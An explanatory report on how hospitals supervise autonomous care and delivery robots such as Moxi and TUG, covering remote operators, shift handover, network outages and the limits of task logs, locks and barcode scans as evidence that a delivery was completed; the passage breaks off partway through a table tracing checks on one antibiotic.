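# Who checks what a care robot has done: supervision, shift handover and responsibility for autonomous robots in hospitals

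## What do care robots in hospitals do without a person beside them?

A care robot does part of the work of caring for hospital patients, from fetching supplies to tasks at the bedside. The term excludes surgical robots, which a surgeon controls during an operation. Hospitals use care robots partly because they are short of staff and partly because their staff spend so much of the day walking. At a cancer centre in Indiana, one medical assistant used to make 10 to 15 trips a day to carry specimens to the hospital laboratory. The trips took her at least 90 minutes a day, according to a supplier's news release quoted by the trade news site PYMNTS. When a robot makes the trips, she gets that time back, but nobody walks with the specimens, so somebody has to find out in another way whether they arrived.

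Researchers often define care robots more broadly. Nieto Agraz, Pfingsthorn and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Robotic Systems for Nursing Care*, included machines for private homes and care homes, and by June 2020 they had found 133 systems, many of them research projects. They looked at each system's proximity, meaning how close it works to the patient and to the caregiver, and its autonomy, meaning how far it can act without someone controlling it. A robot with low autonomy needs direct control or a lot of input. One with medium autonomy either stops at some point until a person does something, or needs a person to check regularly that all is well. A highly autonomous robot can operate with no user controlling it.

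A robot rated as highly autonomous may still work beside a person. Nieto Agraz and colleagues gave a high autonomy rating to Yurina, a robot that lifts and moves patients, although a caregiver works right next to it, gives it commands by voice or touchscreen, and can see what it is doing. They gave the same rating to TUG, a hospital transport robot. TUG spends most of its working time at a distance from the staff, so nobody on the ward sees most of what it does.

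High autonomy also doesn't settle who makes the awkward decisions. In one example from the survey, a robot's battery runs low just as it should be preparing a critical medicine. It could do the job and then stand idle, or charge first and bring the medicine late. It could also pass the decision to a nurse or the patient, and the German Ethics Council favours sharing such decisions. Passing it to a nurse only works if the nurse is within reach and knows that the robot is waiting for an answer.

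### Carrying, talking and lifting

Most care robots in use in hospitals carry things. *Robots mobiles autonomes pour le transport de charges lourdes en milieu hospitalier* (Larocque, Nourissat and Rhainds, 2025), an assessment for three public health organisations in Quebec, describes two designs. An automated guided vehicle follows a fixed route along physical guides. An autonomous mobile robot uses sensors and a map to choose its own route and steer around people and obstacles. Autonomous mobile robots cope better with crowded corridors, but because they choose their own routes, it is harder to guess where one is at a given minute.

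A wheeled robot with an arm is called a mobile manipulator, and it can pick things up as well as carry them. Examples are Moxi, from the Texas company Diligent Robotics, and Nurabot, from the Taiwanese manufacturer Foxconn.

A smaller group of robots take measurements from patients or talk to them. Pepper, a 120-centimetre robot with a tablet on its chest, has worked on the children's ward of Padua's university hospital since September 2016, where it distracts children before a blood test or an operation. Avvenire's *Robot umanoidi in ospedale* (2026) describes it as a tool used by doctors, nurses, psychologists and educators, not a medical device or a therapist. Alter-Ego, at another Italian hospital, can stand in for a doctor who is working remotely. It can also bring a patient a bottle of water or guide someone to treatment, according to Digital Journal's *'Alter-Ego'* (2026), though those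 errands look much more like a transport robot's work.

When a robot touches or moves patients, a person stays close. The ALTA Platform, which Bruyère Health in Ottawa and several other Canadian hospitals use, rolls under a patient, checks its alignment and slides the patient from a bed to a stretcher or a scanner table. Such a transfer used to need two or three people, but now one trained staff member directs it at the push of a button, as University of Ottawa's *Robotic Platform Eases Patient Transfers at Bruyère Health* explains. This is far riskier than carrying a box of dressings but much easier to check, because the person who started the transfer is standing there when it ends.

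### What hospitals were using in 2026

Moxi is probably the best-known care robot in routine use. Its maker, Diligent Robotics, says it has operated for five years in more than 25 American hospitals. In August 2026 the company began to roll out Moxi 2.0, which it says can run for up to nine hours at a stretch and 18 hours a day (The Robot Report, *Five years of operation shape Diligent Robotics rollout of Moxi 2.0*, 2026). Children's Hospital Los Angeles, which has gone from two Moxi robots to three, counts more than 40,000 deliveries.

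Hospitals can also buy TUG. HCA Florida JFK Hospital uses robots from a third company, Relay Robotics, to carry specimens, medicines and equipment, PYMNTS reported. Hancock Health, the Indiana network with the cancer centre, has sent specimens to its laboratory by robot since August 2025.

Neura Robotics launched a healthcare unit on September 30, 2026, with a robot that moves empty hospital beds. The company estimates that each robot would free more than 1,300 hours of staff time a year, PYMNTS reported. This is a sales projection made at launch, so it is weak evidence of how much time hospitals would save.

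Nurabot is between trial and routine use. Taichung Veterans General Hospital in Taiwan tested it on one ward in 2025, where it took wound-care kits and health leaflets to the bedside. Other hospitals, including Taipei Veterans General Hospital, have since begun to introduce it. Foxconn estimates that it saves nurses two to three hours a day and cuts their workload by up to 30%. These details come from *AI機器人護理師走入病房 掀醫療革命*, an article on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. The article also lists medicine delivery and some of the night rounds among the robot's duties. The Taichung hospital's deputy head of nursing described a more modest role, delivering kits and leaflets, and said she hoped nursing robots would one day recognise individual patients and help to move them.

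Several hospitals are still at the pilot stage. The university hospital in Sherbrooke, Quebec, has one robot, THEO, which takes specimens from the wards to the laboratories. Bossé (2026) reported in *THEO, le nouveau robot du CHUS* that the robot drove its routes without specimens from July to October before it carried real ones, and that the hospital plans to have up to four robots by the summer of 2027. Elsewhere in Quebec, Larocque and colleagues describe a cart-pulling robot for meals, linen and waste that had completed three days of hospital trials by the time of their assessment.

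Moscow has had six delivery robots in two hospitals since March 2026. A deputy mayor says they have travelled more than 2,000 kilometres and freed almost 3,000 hours of staff time, according to Российская газета's *В стационарах используют роботов на всех этапах оказания медпомощи* (2026). A person walking at four kilometres an hour would cover 2,000 kilometres in 500 hours, so the city's estimate must include much more than walking time.

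Humanoid robots for clinical work remain in the laboratory. In *Humanoids in Hospitals*, Atar, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested a Unitree G1, a commercially made humanoid, in seven medical procedures on simulators and manikins. An operator without clinical training controlled the robot's arms and hands throughout, using motion trackers, cameras and a foot pedal. When the robot squeezed a ventilation bag with both hands while a person held the mask in place, 93.3% of the breaths it delivered were within the target volume, compared with 93%, 53% and 80% for three human participants. When it had to hold the mask with one hand and squeeze the bag with the other, it struggled to keep the seal.

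The G1's hardware limited other procedures. Opening a patient's mouth for a breathing tube takes about 44 newtons of force, more than the robot can exert, so a person had to help pull. When the robot held a stethoscope, it picked up the robot's own vibrations. Because a human made every decision, the experiment tested the robot's physical abilities but not its judgement. Plans for less ambitious robots are also not yet close to hospital use. Müller's *So soll dieser Roboter künftig Pflegekräfte entlasten und Patienten unterhalten* describes a German project to rebuild an existing robot, the Workerbot9, to support nurses and entertain patients.

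Few studies cover the kinds of robots hospitals have bought. In *A systematic review of collaborative robots for nurses*, Babalola, Gaston and colleagues (2024) found 28 peer-reviewed articles published since 2018. Most concerned patient-care robots for jobs such as delivering medication, monitoring vital signs or keeping someone company, and few concerned robots meant to relieve nurses of logistical work. Little of the evidence came from the United States, even though TUG and Moxi are on sale there. Larocque and colleagues searched for work published between January 2023 and June 2025 on how heavy-load robots affect the health and safety of people in hospitals. They found a general guidance note from the European Agency for Safety and Health at Work and an unpublished paper on automation and mental health, neither about hospitals.

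The robots with the longest service records are transport robots, and fairly little independent research covers them. Those records can show whether a robot gets a box of tubes to the laboratory. Hospitals haven't been running robots alone at the bedside, so the records can't show whether a robot could safely turn a patient at night with no staff in the room.

### One delivery, step by step

A mission is one complete robot task, from request and loading to receipt by a person or place. The word is useful because "delivery" tends to suggest only the driving, which robots have largely taken over. The table shows a typical transport mission and the parts of it that people still do.

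| Step | What the robot or its system does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Starts on a timetable or answers a call | Set the timetable or make the call |
| Loading | Comes to the collection point | Put the right item in the right compartment |
| Travel | Finds its way and avoids obstacles | Leave it room to pass |
| Lifts and doors | Operates those that have an electronic connection | Open the others |
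| Arrival | Stops at a set place and may send a notice | See the notice and come |
| Unlocking | Keeps the compartment locked until then | Identify themselves and open it |
| Receipt | Waits | Take the item out and see that it is the right one |
| Return | Drives back, or on to the next job | Reload it with empties or waste, and send it off |

*Hancock Health Expands Robot Specimen Delivery to Parkway Building* (2026), a company release from Arrive AI, describes the plan for Hancock Health's newest robot route. Staff at an outpatient building used to carry specimens to the laboratory in large batches, two or three times a day. Under the plan, they place the specimens in a secure cabinet, and a robot collects them four or five times a day, with extra runs on demand for urgent specimens. The laboratory receives a notice when a delivery arrives, but the notice doesn't confirm that someone took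 out the right tubes.

In Sherbrooke, the robot THEO has locked compartments and an electronic badge that opens automatic doors and works the lifts, according to Infobae's *Un hospital de Canadá incorpora un robot autónomo para agilizar los análisis* (2026). Stickers on the floor mark where it has to stop. The hospital leaves fragile material and urgent specimens to its transport staff, because those trips may call for a quick reaction or a judgement on the spot. Hancock Health has much the same kind of robot but plans to let it take urgent orders.

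A delivery robot that drives itself can still need a lot of human work, as shown by a study of meal deliveries at a home for older people, which Larocque and colleagues summarise. The robot stood 158 centimetres tall and could carry 120 kilograms, and the researchers limited it to half a metre per second. Fifteen minutes before the meal, it went from the dining room to the kitchen, where staff opened the doors for it, loaded it with food and drink and sent it back. Other employees unloaded it and served the residents. After the meal, staff loaded it with dirty dishes and returned it to the kitchen, where it had to be unloaded again. Staff who worked with it directly thought it safer than the old trolleys, which are hard to steer and can tip over. But it replaced little more than the pushing of a trolley, and every trip depended on someone being ready at both ends. The distance the robot drove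 therefore doesn't measure how much staff time each trip took.

### Who can check, and when

Three groups of people can check a care robot's work, and each sees a different part of it. The first group is the ward, laboratory and pharmacy staff, who handle the items it carries before and after the trip. They are the ones who can tell that a drawer holds the wrong medicine, but they usually don't know what happened during the trip.

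The hospital's technical staff maintain what the robots depend on, such as the network, lifts and automatic doors. Some hospitals also employ a dedicated team to run and monitor the robots. In Moscow, the head of the delivery pilot said the project had to work out routes and loading points, train staff and organise permanent technical support for them (Агентство городских новостей «Москва», *Роботы-доставщики помогают московским врачам уделять больше времени пациентам*). Months into the pilot, his team was still simplifying how users identify themselves to the robot and making the status of a delivery easier to see, both of which directly affect whether a nurse can check the robot's work.

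The supplier knows more about the robot than anyone else does, but less about the patient. It may employ remote operators, who monitor robots from outside the ward and help them when they are stuck. It can also compare hospitals, and Diligent uses data from its whole fleet in the software that steers every Moxi. Commercial terms also keep suppliers involved. Neura leases its bed robot for a fixed monthly fee, and Serve Robotics, which bought Diligent in January 2026, expects $200,000 to $400,000 a year from each hospital that runs Moxi.

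People can watch a care robot during a mission and step in, or review what happened afterwards. In a review, the source of the information matters a great deal. The task log is the robot system's own record of what it was asked to do and what it reports having done. A completion check is evidence from another source that the mission achieved its purpose, such as a technician's scan of the tubes that came out of the drawer. Supervision in hospitals includes both watching the robot and reviewing its missions later.

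The remaining checks are inspection, cleaning, maintenance and repeat testing, which happen at intervals whether or not anything has gone wrong. Testing only once before the robot starts, as Sherbrooke did with its months of empty runs, may not be enough. Diligent advertises that Moxi's software keeps learning from the fleet, so a robot that passed its tests in August may be running different software by October.

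According to an article in 聯合新聞網, Nurabot never tires and needs no shift handover, but the nurses around it do. If Moxi 2.0 really runs for 18 hours a day, it works longer than even a twelve-hour shift. A nurse who starts in the evening may then be sent something that a colleague put in the robot's drawer before going home.

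## Who watches the robot while it is working?

A nurse waiting for a medicine will notice that the robot is late, but she can't see from the ward where it has stopped. The hospital's own robot team, if it has one, may be able to see where it is, and can walk over to it. Remote operators can follow a robot from another city and sometimes get it moving again, but they can't lift a box out of its way. Hospitals combine these arrangements. A hospital that uses TUG or Moxi gets remote operators with the robot, and its nurses will also meet the robot in the corridor, even if nobody has asked them to watch it.

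### Ward staff

At Christiana Hospital in Delaware, nurses send the Moxi robot on errands from the touchscreen on its chest and use their badges to open its drawers when it makes a delivery. In WHYY's *‘I’m mesmerized’*, a nurse there said the robot sometimes arrives without notice, makes a noise and says it has come for a pickup. She won't hear it if it gets stuck two floors down.

A nurse will notice that a robot hasn't arrived only if she is expecting it. Diligent's chief executive, Andrea Thomaz, told WHYY that the company wants the electronic health record to start some errands, so that a discharge order, for example, would send Moxi off without a nurse calling it. In an earlier interview with IEEE Spectrum, she suggested that a robot could work all night to prepare for the next shift. Both ideas would save nurses the trouble of asking, but they would also leave nobody on the ward waiting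 for the delivery. A robot that stalls at three in the morning could then stand there until the day staff come in.

A robot can also be late without being faulty. During Moxi's early trials in Houston, people taking selfies with it on one walkway delayed it by 10 or 15 minutes, and Diligent learned to send it along an emptier corridor. When a crowd holds up a robot, there may be no fault to trigger an alarm, but the nurse expecting it still has to wait.

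When a robot often gets stuck, ward staff end up doing much of the watching. Proof News' *Can Robots Help Busy Nurses?* describes what happened at MultiCare, a hospital group in Washington state that had 14 Moxi robots at the peak of its pilot. Atalia Lapkin, an intensive care nurse at its Good Samaritan Hospital, said the robot lost its way, couldn't work out which lift to take and turned in circles when something blocked its charging spot. Eventually it needed a handler to go with it. She and her colleagues stopped giving it blood samples, because if one reached the laboratory too late, someone would have to draw blood again from a critically ill patient. Someone watching from a distance would probably have missed another problem, at the group's Tacoma General hospital, where a nurse said that Moxi had followed a colleague into a lift and wedged her into a corner until it got off.

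Good Samaritan stopped using the robots in July 2024 and Tacoma General in August 2025. Thomaz replied that Diligent had kept engineers on site for an extended period and used the experience to improve how the robot handles lifts. The nurses' accounts come from a few people, some anonymous, and their union had already published a mock obituary for the robot. But Tacoma General's managers also wrote that staff hadn't used the robots much. Proof News contacted 14 Moxi hospitals; five confirmed they still ran the programme, and the others didn't answer.

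Nurses at a hospital in Elmhurst, near Chicago, at first worried that the robot would break down with a medication inside or get stuck in a hallway. They grew more confident after a successful trial, Medical Xpress (2022) reported. Diligent's workers accompany the robots when they first start at a hospital, so ward staff may first see the robot working alongside a helper who later leaves.

Hospitals can limit the harm from a stuck robot by choosing what it carries. A Penn Medicine hospital with two robots uses them for routine specimens such as urine samples and has people carry anything urgent or chilled, much as Sherbrooke does. If a robot gets stuck, the delay is then only an inconvenience, and the ward has time to find out about it.

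### The hospital's own robot team

Hallym University Sacred Heart Hospital in Anyang, South Korea, has 77 service robots in 11 categories. They carry medicines and specimens, take supplies to wards, guide visitors and give patients health information. The hospital's parent organisation, Hallym University Medical Center, has a Command Center for them. The Asia Business Daily's *Hallym University Sacred Heart Hospital Partners with Blue Robin* describes it as a dedicated robotics organisation, and Sports Chosun's *한림대성심병원, 휴머노이드 로봇 기반 스마트 병원 나섰다* (2026) as the department in charge of robots. Neither article explains who works there, whether any of them are nurses, whether the centre is open at night or how it tells a ward that a robot has failed. The Command Center is good evidence that a hospital can put specific staff in charge of its robots, but the articles give too little detail for other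 hospitals to use it as a model yet.

The hospital bought its robots from several makers, including LG, Hyundai Robotics and KT, and runs them through one control system, Sollink. According to The Asia Business Daily's *"Robots Are Not Difficult"... Marosol Lowers the Barrier to Robot Adoption*, Sollink can monitor and command all of them together. Someone using Sollink could notice a stopped robot on any floor and send another, which a nurse on a ward can't do.

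The robots also go where ward staff cannot watch them. An outdoor robot called GAEMI carries medicines and documents 300 metres across a road between the main building and an annex. Staff enter the destination in an app and the robot sets off. In *Delivering medicine 300m away... "Our hospital's hidden worker"* (Lee, 2024), a reporter followed the robot along the route and saw it wait at a pedestrian crossing for the lights to change.

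Marosol, which develops Sollink and also trades as Bigwave Robotics, sells hospitals a package in which it chooses the robots, sets them up and plans their work. In The Robot Report's *Bigwave Robotics offers robotics as a service for hospitals* (2024), the company argues that hospitals without experience of robots struggle from the start and find malfunctions hard to deal with. Marosol has an obvious interest in making that argument, but Hallym is one of its customers, which suggests that even a hospital with a robot department relies on a supplier for part of the work.

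Hallym's director said in 2024 that employees who had once doubted the robots now said they couldn't do their jobs without them. The hospital also says that its pharmacy team uses robots the most, and that nurses no longer need to come down to fetch medicines. Bizhankook's *Increasing Number of 'Robots' in Hospitals* repeats the pharmacy claim, but reports that in Korean hospitals generally, support staff are mostly satisfied while medical staff don't feel much benefit and want the robots to be faster and safer. In the article, an unnamed professor at another large hospital said that a person carries a specimen just as fast and that a conveyor belt is simpler and less prone to accidents.

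Nobody measured that view at Hallym, so it doesn't refute the hospital. Both could be true, since a pharmacist who no longer hands over medicines at a counter may gain more than a doctor who never collected them. The hospital's usage figures are a rough check. It counted 31,267 uses from August 2022 to March 2024, and 80,667 in total by January 2026. If it counted the same way throughout, the later period averaged about 2,200 uses a month, slightly fewer than the 2,305 it recorded in December 2023, and only about one use per robot per day. A use might be a short delivery or a long round of the corridors, but the figures don't suggest that most nurses meet a working robot many times in a shift.

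A job advertisement from Cedars-Sinai, a large hospital in Los Angeles, describes a robot team's work much more clearly. *AGVS Dock Technician* (2026) is for an eight-hour night shift with the automated guided vehicles that move waste and linen. The technician watches the vehicles in the dock area, clears anything that blocks their path and presses the emergency stop when necessary. The technician reports malfunctions to a lead technician or a supervisor. The job requires a high-school diploma and pays $25 to $36.42 an hour.

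This arrangement is workable for rubbish because nobody on the wards is waiting for it. The technician sees the dock but not the wards, and the advertisement doesn't mention calling a nurse. A hospital that wanted the same team to look after medicine deliveries would have to add that step.

Some of the people who watch robots in hospitals work for the supplier. Diligent Robotics' *Clinical Robot Associate* advertises a part-time post at Northwestern in Chicago, monitoring and helping the robots on site and talking to hospital staff about them. The post averages three nine-to-five shifts a week, or 24 of the week's 168 hours, so the hospital needs someone else to watch the robots at night.

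### Remote operators

Aethon monitors its TUG robots from a centre in Pittsburgh, which it calls Command Center. Aethon's *It's more than a delivery robot, and we provide much more* says that the centre monitors a hospital's robots in real time, day and night, and steps in when necessary. In an interview quoted in Yardi's *Medical Robots*, Tony Melanson, Aethon's vice-president of marketing, said that an algorithm detects when a robot has a problem and a support technician responds. He said that the technicians resolve over 97% of alerts remotely, without involving anyone at the hospital. For the rest, they send a hospital employee to move the robot or whatever is in its way.

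If the 97% is right, remote operators spare ward staff many interruptions. But the figure is old, comes from the company's own marketing department, and was given without the total number of alerts. A hospital whose robots raised 100 alerts a day would still have to send someone out about three times a day. The figure also counts only problems that set off an alert, so it misses errors such as a robot arriving on time with the wrong drawer full.

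Diligent's remote operators work in Austin. Diligent Robotics' *Technical Support Specialist* (2026), a job advertisement from August, asks for people to monitor the fleet and give live support, including at night and on weekends. If they can't solve a problem at the first attempt, they write a detailed ticket and pass it to another department at Diligent. They contact the hospital "when needed". They must also complete training in HIPAA, the American law on health information privacy, which suggests that Diligent expects them to come across patients' health information.

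The work seems to have become more demanding. In an older copy of the advertisement, *Technical Support Specialist*, Diligent Robotics required no experience with robots and hoped for video game enthusiasts. That copy mentioned monitoring the fleet but not live troubleshooting or escalation. The newer copy calls for "critical thinking for unplanned scenarios". Neither lists a clinical qualification, although the company would like people who have worked in healthcare or shadowed someone there. An operator may therefore know why a robot has stopped but not whether the patient can wait for what it is carrying.

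### A medicine stuck in a corridor

If a TUG stops halfway while taking an antibiotic from the pharmacy to a ward, we can work out from Melanson's description what should happen next. That description is a supplier's account of normal practice, not a record of a real incident.

1. The software detects a problem and alerts the Command Center in Pittsburgh. At this point the nurse knows only that the medicine hasn't come, if she has noticed.
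2. A technician in Pittsburgh tries to solve the problem remotely. If this works, the robot drives on and arrives late.
3. If it doesn't work, the technician gets a hospital employee to go to the robot. Melanson didn't say which employee, so the hospital has to decide who takes that call at two in the afternoon and who takes it at two in the morning.
4. The employee clears the way or moves the robot. If it still won't run, someone has to take the antibiotic out. TUG's medicine compartments open only to people whose fingerprint or other biometric the system recognises, and the person who found the robot may not be one of them.
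5. Someone carries the antibiotic to the ward, or the pharmacy prepares another dose. Aethon's local technicians come later if the robot needs repair.

None of these steps includes telling the nurse. Melanson says staff can look at a screen that shows where the medicine is and who received it, which saves the pharmacy many phone calls. This helps a nurse who has the screen in front of her and thinks to look, but she can't tell from the medicine's location whether help is on its way or whether she should ask for another dose now.

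If Moxi were delayed while carrying medication, the first call would go to an operator in Austin, who would decide when to tell the hospital. The operator could reasonably wait to phone until the robot needs physical help, but the nurse needs to know as soon as the delay threatens the time of the dose. The pharmacy is probably best placed to warn the nurse because it knows what is in the drawer and when the patient is due to have it, but someone first has to tell the pharmacy about the delay.

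### When the network fails

Remote operators depend on a connection to the robot. According to The Robot Report, Diligent says that all of Moxi's safety and autonomy functions run on the robot itself, so it can finish a task without Wi-Fi, and that it can switch to the mobile phone network where a hospital's own network has dead zones. If the Wi-Fi fails but the phone signal holds, the operators in Austin can presumably still follow the robot. If both fail, Moxi may well carry on to the ward, but the operators can't see it, help it or tell whether it is still making its delivery or is stuck behind a linen cart.

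Robots can also depend on the building's equipment to get around. Moxi can press lift buttons with its arm, but TUG relies on an electronic link to the lifts, using hardware and software supplied by Aethon. TUG can also connect to automatic doors and fire alarms. If those links fail along with the Wi-Fi, a working TUG could get stuck outside a lift.

*Flexible Control and Task Manager System for Non-Contact Delivery Robots*, by Cho, Lee and colleagues at the Korea Institute of Science and Technology, describes a robot designed for Covid isolation centres, where a breakdown could force staff to go in and risk infection. The control system sends the robot a whole list of tasks at once. A program on the robot splits each task into smaller ones, such as driving to a place, finding the table and putting the item on it. The robot can then finish the list and drive home even if it loses contact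 with the control system. While the connection holds, the robot reports its position, battery level and current task, and a person can stop it or change its list.

The robot sends its live sensor data directly to the watcher's browser over a separate channel. If the control system loses its connection to the robot, the watcher can still see the robot's surroundings but cannot command it through the control system. This is an improvement on a single link, but both channels still need some network between the robot and the watcher, so in a complete outage the robot would keep working without the watcher being able to see it.

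The team ran the robot for 79 days on a test route with four delivery points. It succeeded in 125 of 149 attempts, or 84%. The researchers went through the robot's stored status reports and found that most of the failures came from its internal USB connections. A robot can therefore stop for reasons unrelated to the network. If that happens during a network outage, the remote operator can't learn of it until the connection returns or someone walks past and reports it.

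People inside the hospital are less affected when the tracking screen is out of date. A robot team that works from a screen such as Sollink's may lose sight of the fleet, but its members know the usual routes and can go and look. The technician at Cedars-Sinai can still clear the path of a vehicle in front of him. Nurses can still see a robot on their ward, but to find one elsewhere they have to phone around or send someone.

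### Should a nurse oversee the fleet?

*The Upcoming Role for Nursing and Assistive Robotics* (Christoforou, Avgousti and colleagues, 2020) proposes that nurses with special training could coordinate and oversee a hospital's robots, and that this could become a new nursing specialisation. The paper is a broad review that gives the idea one sentence and doesn't test it. The best argument for it is probably that when three robots stop at once, one of them carrying an antibiotic, a nurse is more likely than a technician to know which delivery can wait, and other nurses may find it easier to accept her judgement.

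The argument against this is that a nurse who leaves the bedside to watch a screen of robots uses up some of the time the robots were meant to free. Nurses are already in short supply, which the same review gives as a reason for using robots at all. Laurel Riek, who studies how people and robots work together at the University of California San Diego, told Proof News that healthcare workers end up babysitting the machines, charging them and helping them when they get stuck. Her first advice to hospitals was to give nurses less work, pay them fairly and employ enough of them.

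The job advertisements also suggest that most of the work doesn't need a nurse. Cedars-Sinai and Diligent ask for people who can monitor several things, clear an obstruction and explain a problem clearly, and neither asks for a nursing licence. Deciding whether a late medicine matters does take clinical knowledge, but that comes up only occasionally, and a technician can phone a nurse about it if the hospital has settled which nurse to phone on each shift.

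## How can staff tell that a robot's task was really done?

When the screen on a ward shows that a robot has completed its mission, it may mean only that the robot has stopped outside the door, or that someone has opened its drawer. A nurse could also take it to mean that her patient has had the antibiotic. "Completed" can stand for four claims, each of which needs its own evidence: the robot arrived, someone took the item out, the right person received it, and the patient got what the prescriber intended.

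### Four meanings of "completed"

Arrival is the easiest part of a task to show. The robot estimates its own position and reports that it has reached its stop, which is usually good enough for a delivery such as a box of dressings. But if the estimate is wrong, the report will be wrong too. Records from a lift or an automatic door provide separate evidence, as does a nurse who sees the robot.

The robot's arrival time doesn't show that someone took the item out. A lock can record that the drawer opened, but people sometimes open a drawer without taking the item. A weight sensor, a camera over the drawer or a scan of the item as someone removes it would be more convincing.

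To show that the right person received the item, the hospital has to know who opened the drawer and which item that person was supposed to take. Badges and fingerprints help only to identify who opened the drawer.

On a typical delivery, the robot can't show that the patient got what the prescriber intended. For a medicine, the evidence is in the medication record, where a nurse documents which dose she gave, to whom and when. For a blood sample, the evidence is a result from the right tube under the right patient's name.

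Hospitals and suppliers often publish delivery counts, which don't separate the four. According to Children's Hospital Los Angeles' *Moxi the Robot*, the hospital's first two robots made more than 2,500 deliveries in just over four months, travelled 132 miles and saved staff 383,000 steps. The hospital doesn't explain at what point it counts a delivery. *Collaborative Robotics, Mobile Platforms, and Total Laboratory Automation in Clinical Diagnostics*, a review, repeats a figure of more than 1.25 million Moxi deliveries. Totals like these show that the robots are moving around hospitals, but they would be the same if one drawer in every thousand held the wrong medicine.

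### What the task log can show

A task log typically records when the request was made, when the robot set off and stopped, each time a drawer was opened, and any faults. It is useful for working out when and why a mission went wrong, as the Korean team did with its robot for isolation centres.

The log is much weaker evidence that a task succeeded, especially if the robot has an arm. It may show that the robot carried out a command without an error, but the command may not have had the intended effect. *HospitalBench* (Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a simulated hospital, where AI models operate a mobile manipulator by choosing commands such as "pick" or "push". In one task the robot had to push a drip stand to within 10 centimetres of a mark. Two of the three models each gave one push command, and the system reported no failure, but the stands ended up 89 and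 52 centimetres from the mark. Both models then used the rest of their 102 permitted commands to look around.

A log can also accurately record an action on the wrong object. In another task, the robot had to take back one of two pairs of forceps. A card, which the model saw only once, named the pair the surgeon wanted to keep. In one run, the robot gripped that pair cleanly and lifted it 33 centimetres, so a log would show a good grasp and lift even though the robot had picked up the wrong forceps.

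The robot's estimate of its own position was also off by 0.4 to 43 centimetres at the end of a run, with a median of 6.7. Such errors hardly matter when a robot is parking in a corridor, but they do when it is putting an instrument on a tray.

Jena and colleagues report only 15 runs, one for each combination of model, task and starting scene, so they can't establish how often a real robot would make such mistakes. They could measure the errors because the simulator stores the true position of every object. A hospital has no such record, so a person or another device has to check where the drip stand is. The law may require the hospital to keep the task log, but its entries can still be wrong.

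### Locks, scans and receipts

Chain of custody is an unbroken record of who or what held an item, from sender to recipient. A locked drawer maintains that chain while nobody is with the item. Moxi's drawers open with a badge and TUG's with a fingerprint. Bizhankook reported that some hospital transport systems in South Korea check the veins in a person's finger before releasing cancer drugs or narcotics. Hyundai and Kia plan to work with Hallym University Medical Center to develop face recognition and tracking for special deliveries.

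A badge record shows whose badge opened the drawer, though a colleague may have borrowed it. A fingerprint record is stronger evidence of who opened the drawer, because a fingerprint is harder to share. But neither record shows what the person took out, or who handles the medicine after she puts it down on a counter and goes to answer a call.

Hospitals also count the narcotics they have left. Georgadarellis, Benjamin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Nursing Work Systems and Identifying Barriers for Robotic Technology Integration*, observed nurses at a large hospital in New England for 53 hours. They noted that a check of certain drugs at the dispensing cabinet every Friday took about 20 minutes. If the count is one ampoule short, staff know that something went wrong, possibly days ago, but they need the chain of custody to find out where.

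Barcode scans link the record to the item itself. If the pharmacy scans each bag into the drawer and the ward scans each bag out, a missing bag will show up as a difference between the two lists of scans.

At Beijing Anzhen Hospital's Tongzhou branch, a dispensing machine prepares discharged patients' take-home medicines in as little as four to ten seconds. Staff then scan traceability codes to verify and record each order, according to People's Daily's *Medical robots facilitate Beijing Anzhen Hospital's smart transformation*. This is a completion check on the dispensing, because a person compares what the machine dispensed with what the patient should have. The scan happens in the pharmacy, so it can't show whether the patient collected or took the medicines. The article doesn't report how many mistakes the scans caught.

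Scanning seems to reduce mistakes. In *Implementation of Medication-Related Technology and Its Impact on Pharmacy Workflow*, dispensing errors fell from 0.0063% to 0.0035% after a hospital introduced barcode checks, and wrong-drug errors fell by more than half. *Simulated medication administration for vulnerable populations using scanning technology* found no difference in errors between scanning and standard practice, but it was a pilot in nursing education, so it is weaker evidence than results from a working hospital.

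The larger problem is that nurses often can't or don't scan barcodes. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* reports that on children's wards, the scanning system ran on laptops that nurses had to wheel from room to room, and that other people often took the laptops for other jobs. New patients needed new wristbands, which depended on an unreliable printer. Liquid medicine ran down the bottles and made the barcodes unreadable. *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, a review, also lists bad network connections and interruptions. Georgadarellis and colleagues watched a nurse try to use a handheld scanner that wasn't working properly, and she didn't know why.

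A hospital can have a barcode scanner for every bed and still have no completion check for many of its doses. One American burn unit aimed for each nurse to scan both the patient's wristband and the medicine at least 95% of the time. *Efforts Used to Increase Nursing Barcode Scan Rates on a Burn Unit* (Thielges, Rogers and Thibodeau, 2025) reports that the unit's compliance in the first three months of 2024 was 58%, 33% and 50%.

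A scan also checks less than a colleague might. In *Facilitators and barriers in using barcode technology to ensure safe medication dispensing*, pharmacists at a children's hospital said that scanning saved time, for example by replacing a second person's manual check of the medicine. That is a clear gain if the second person only compared names, but she might also have noticed that the fluid was cloudy or the medicine had expired. Many barcodes identify the product without giving its expiry date. A robot may not catch these problems either. *Nurse's Mechanical Helper*, an article on the robot Moxi, reports that when the American Nurses Association assessed it at three Texas hospitals in 2020, one worry was that it couldn't read expiry dates.

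For specimens, the best completion check is probably the laboratory's receipt. When a technician scans a tube into the laboratory's system, the entry shows that the tube arrived, when it arrived and whose it is, and none of this depends on the robot. But the laboratory won't notice a missing tube if it doesn't know the tube was sent. If the ward sent six tubes and the laboratory scanned five, nobody will know to look for the sixth in the robot's drawer until someone compares the two lists.

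A pharmacy can use receipts in the same way when a robot brings back unused medicines. The pharmacy scans the medicines in and compares them with what the ward says it returned.

### One antibiotic, check by check

Qilu Hospital in Qingdao, China, has most of these checks in one system. *Impact of smart and digital transformation on pharmacy intravenous admixture services* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes its central pharmacy unit, which prepares about 3,500 infusion bags a day for 40 wards. A pharmacist reviews each order, and a labelling machine stops if the bag of fluid doesn't match the label. Staff scan every finished bag, pack the bags by ward, put them in the robot's compartments and enter the destinations on its screen.

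Each robot can serve four wards per trip, and only designated staff can open their ward's compartment. Cameras record the journey and the retrieval. Nurses can follow the delivery on a computer or handheld device.

The table follows an antibiotic for a patient in bed 12, in a hospital that has all of these checks and also scans bags on arrival and at the bedside.

| Check | An error it would catch | An error it would miss |
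|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist reviews the order | A dose too high for this patient | Any mistake in preparation or delivery |
| Machine compares fluid and label | The wrong fluid | The wrong antibiotic in the right fluid |
| Staff scan the finished bag | A bag whose label matches no current order | The wrong contents under the right label |
| Task log | A robot that never arrived | A bag in the wrong compartment |
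| Lock | A visitor or another ward's nurse at the drawer | A nurse who opens the drawer and leaves a bag behind |
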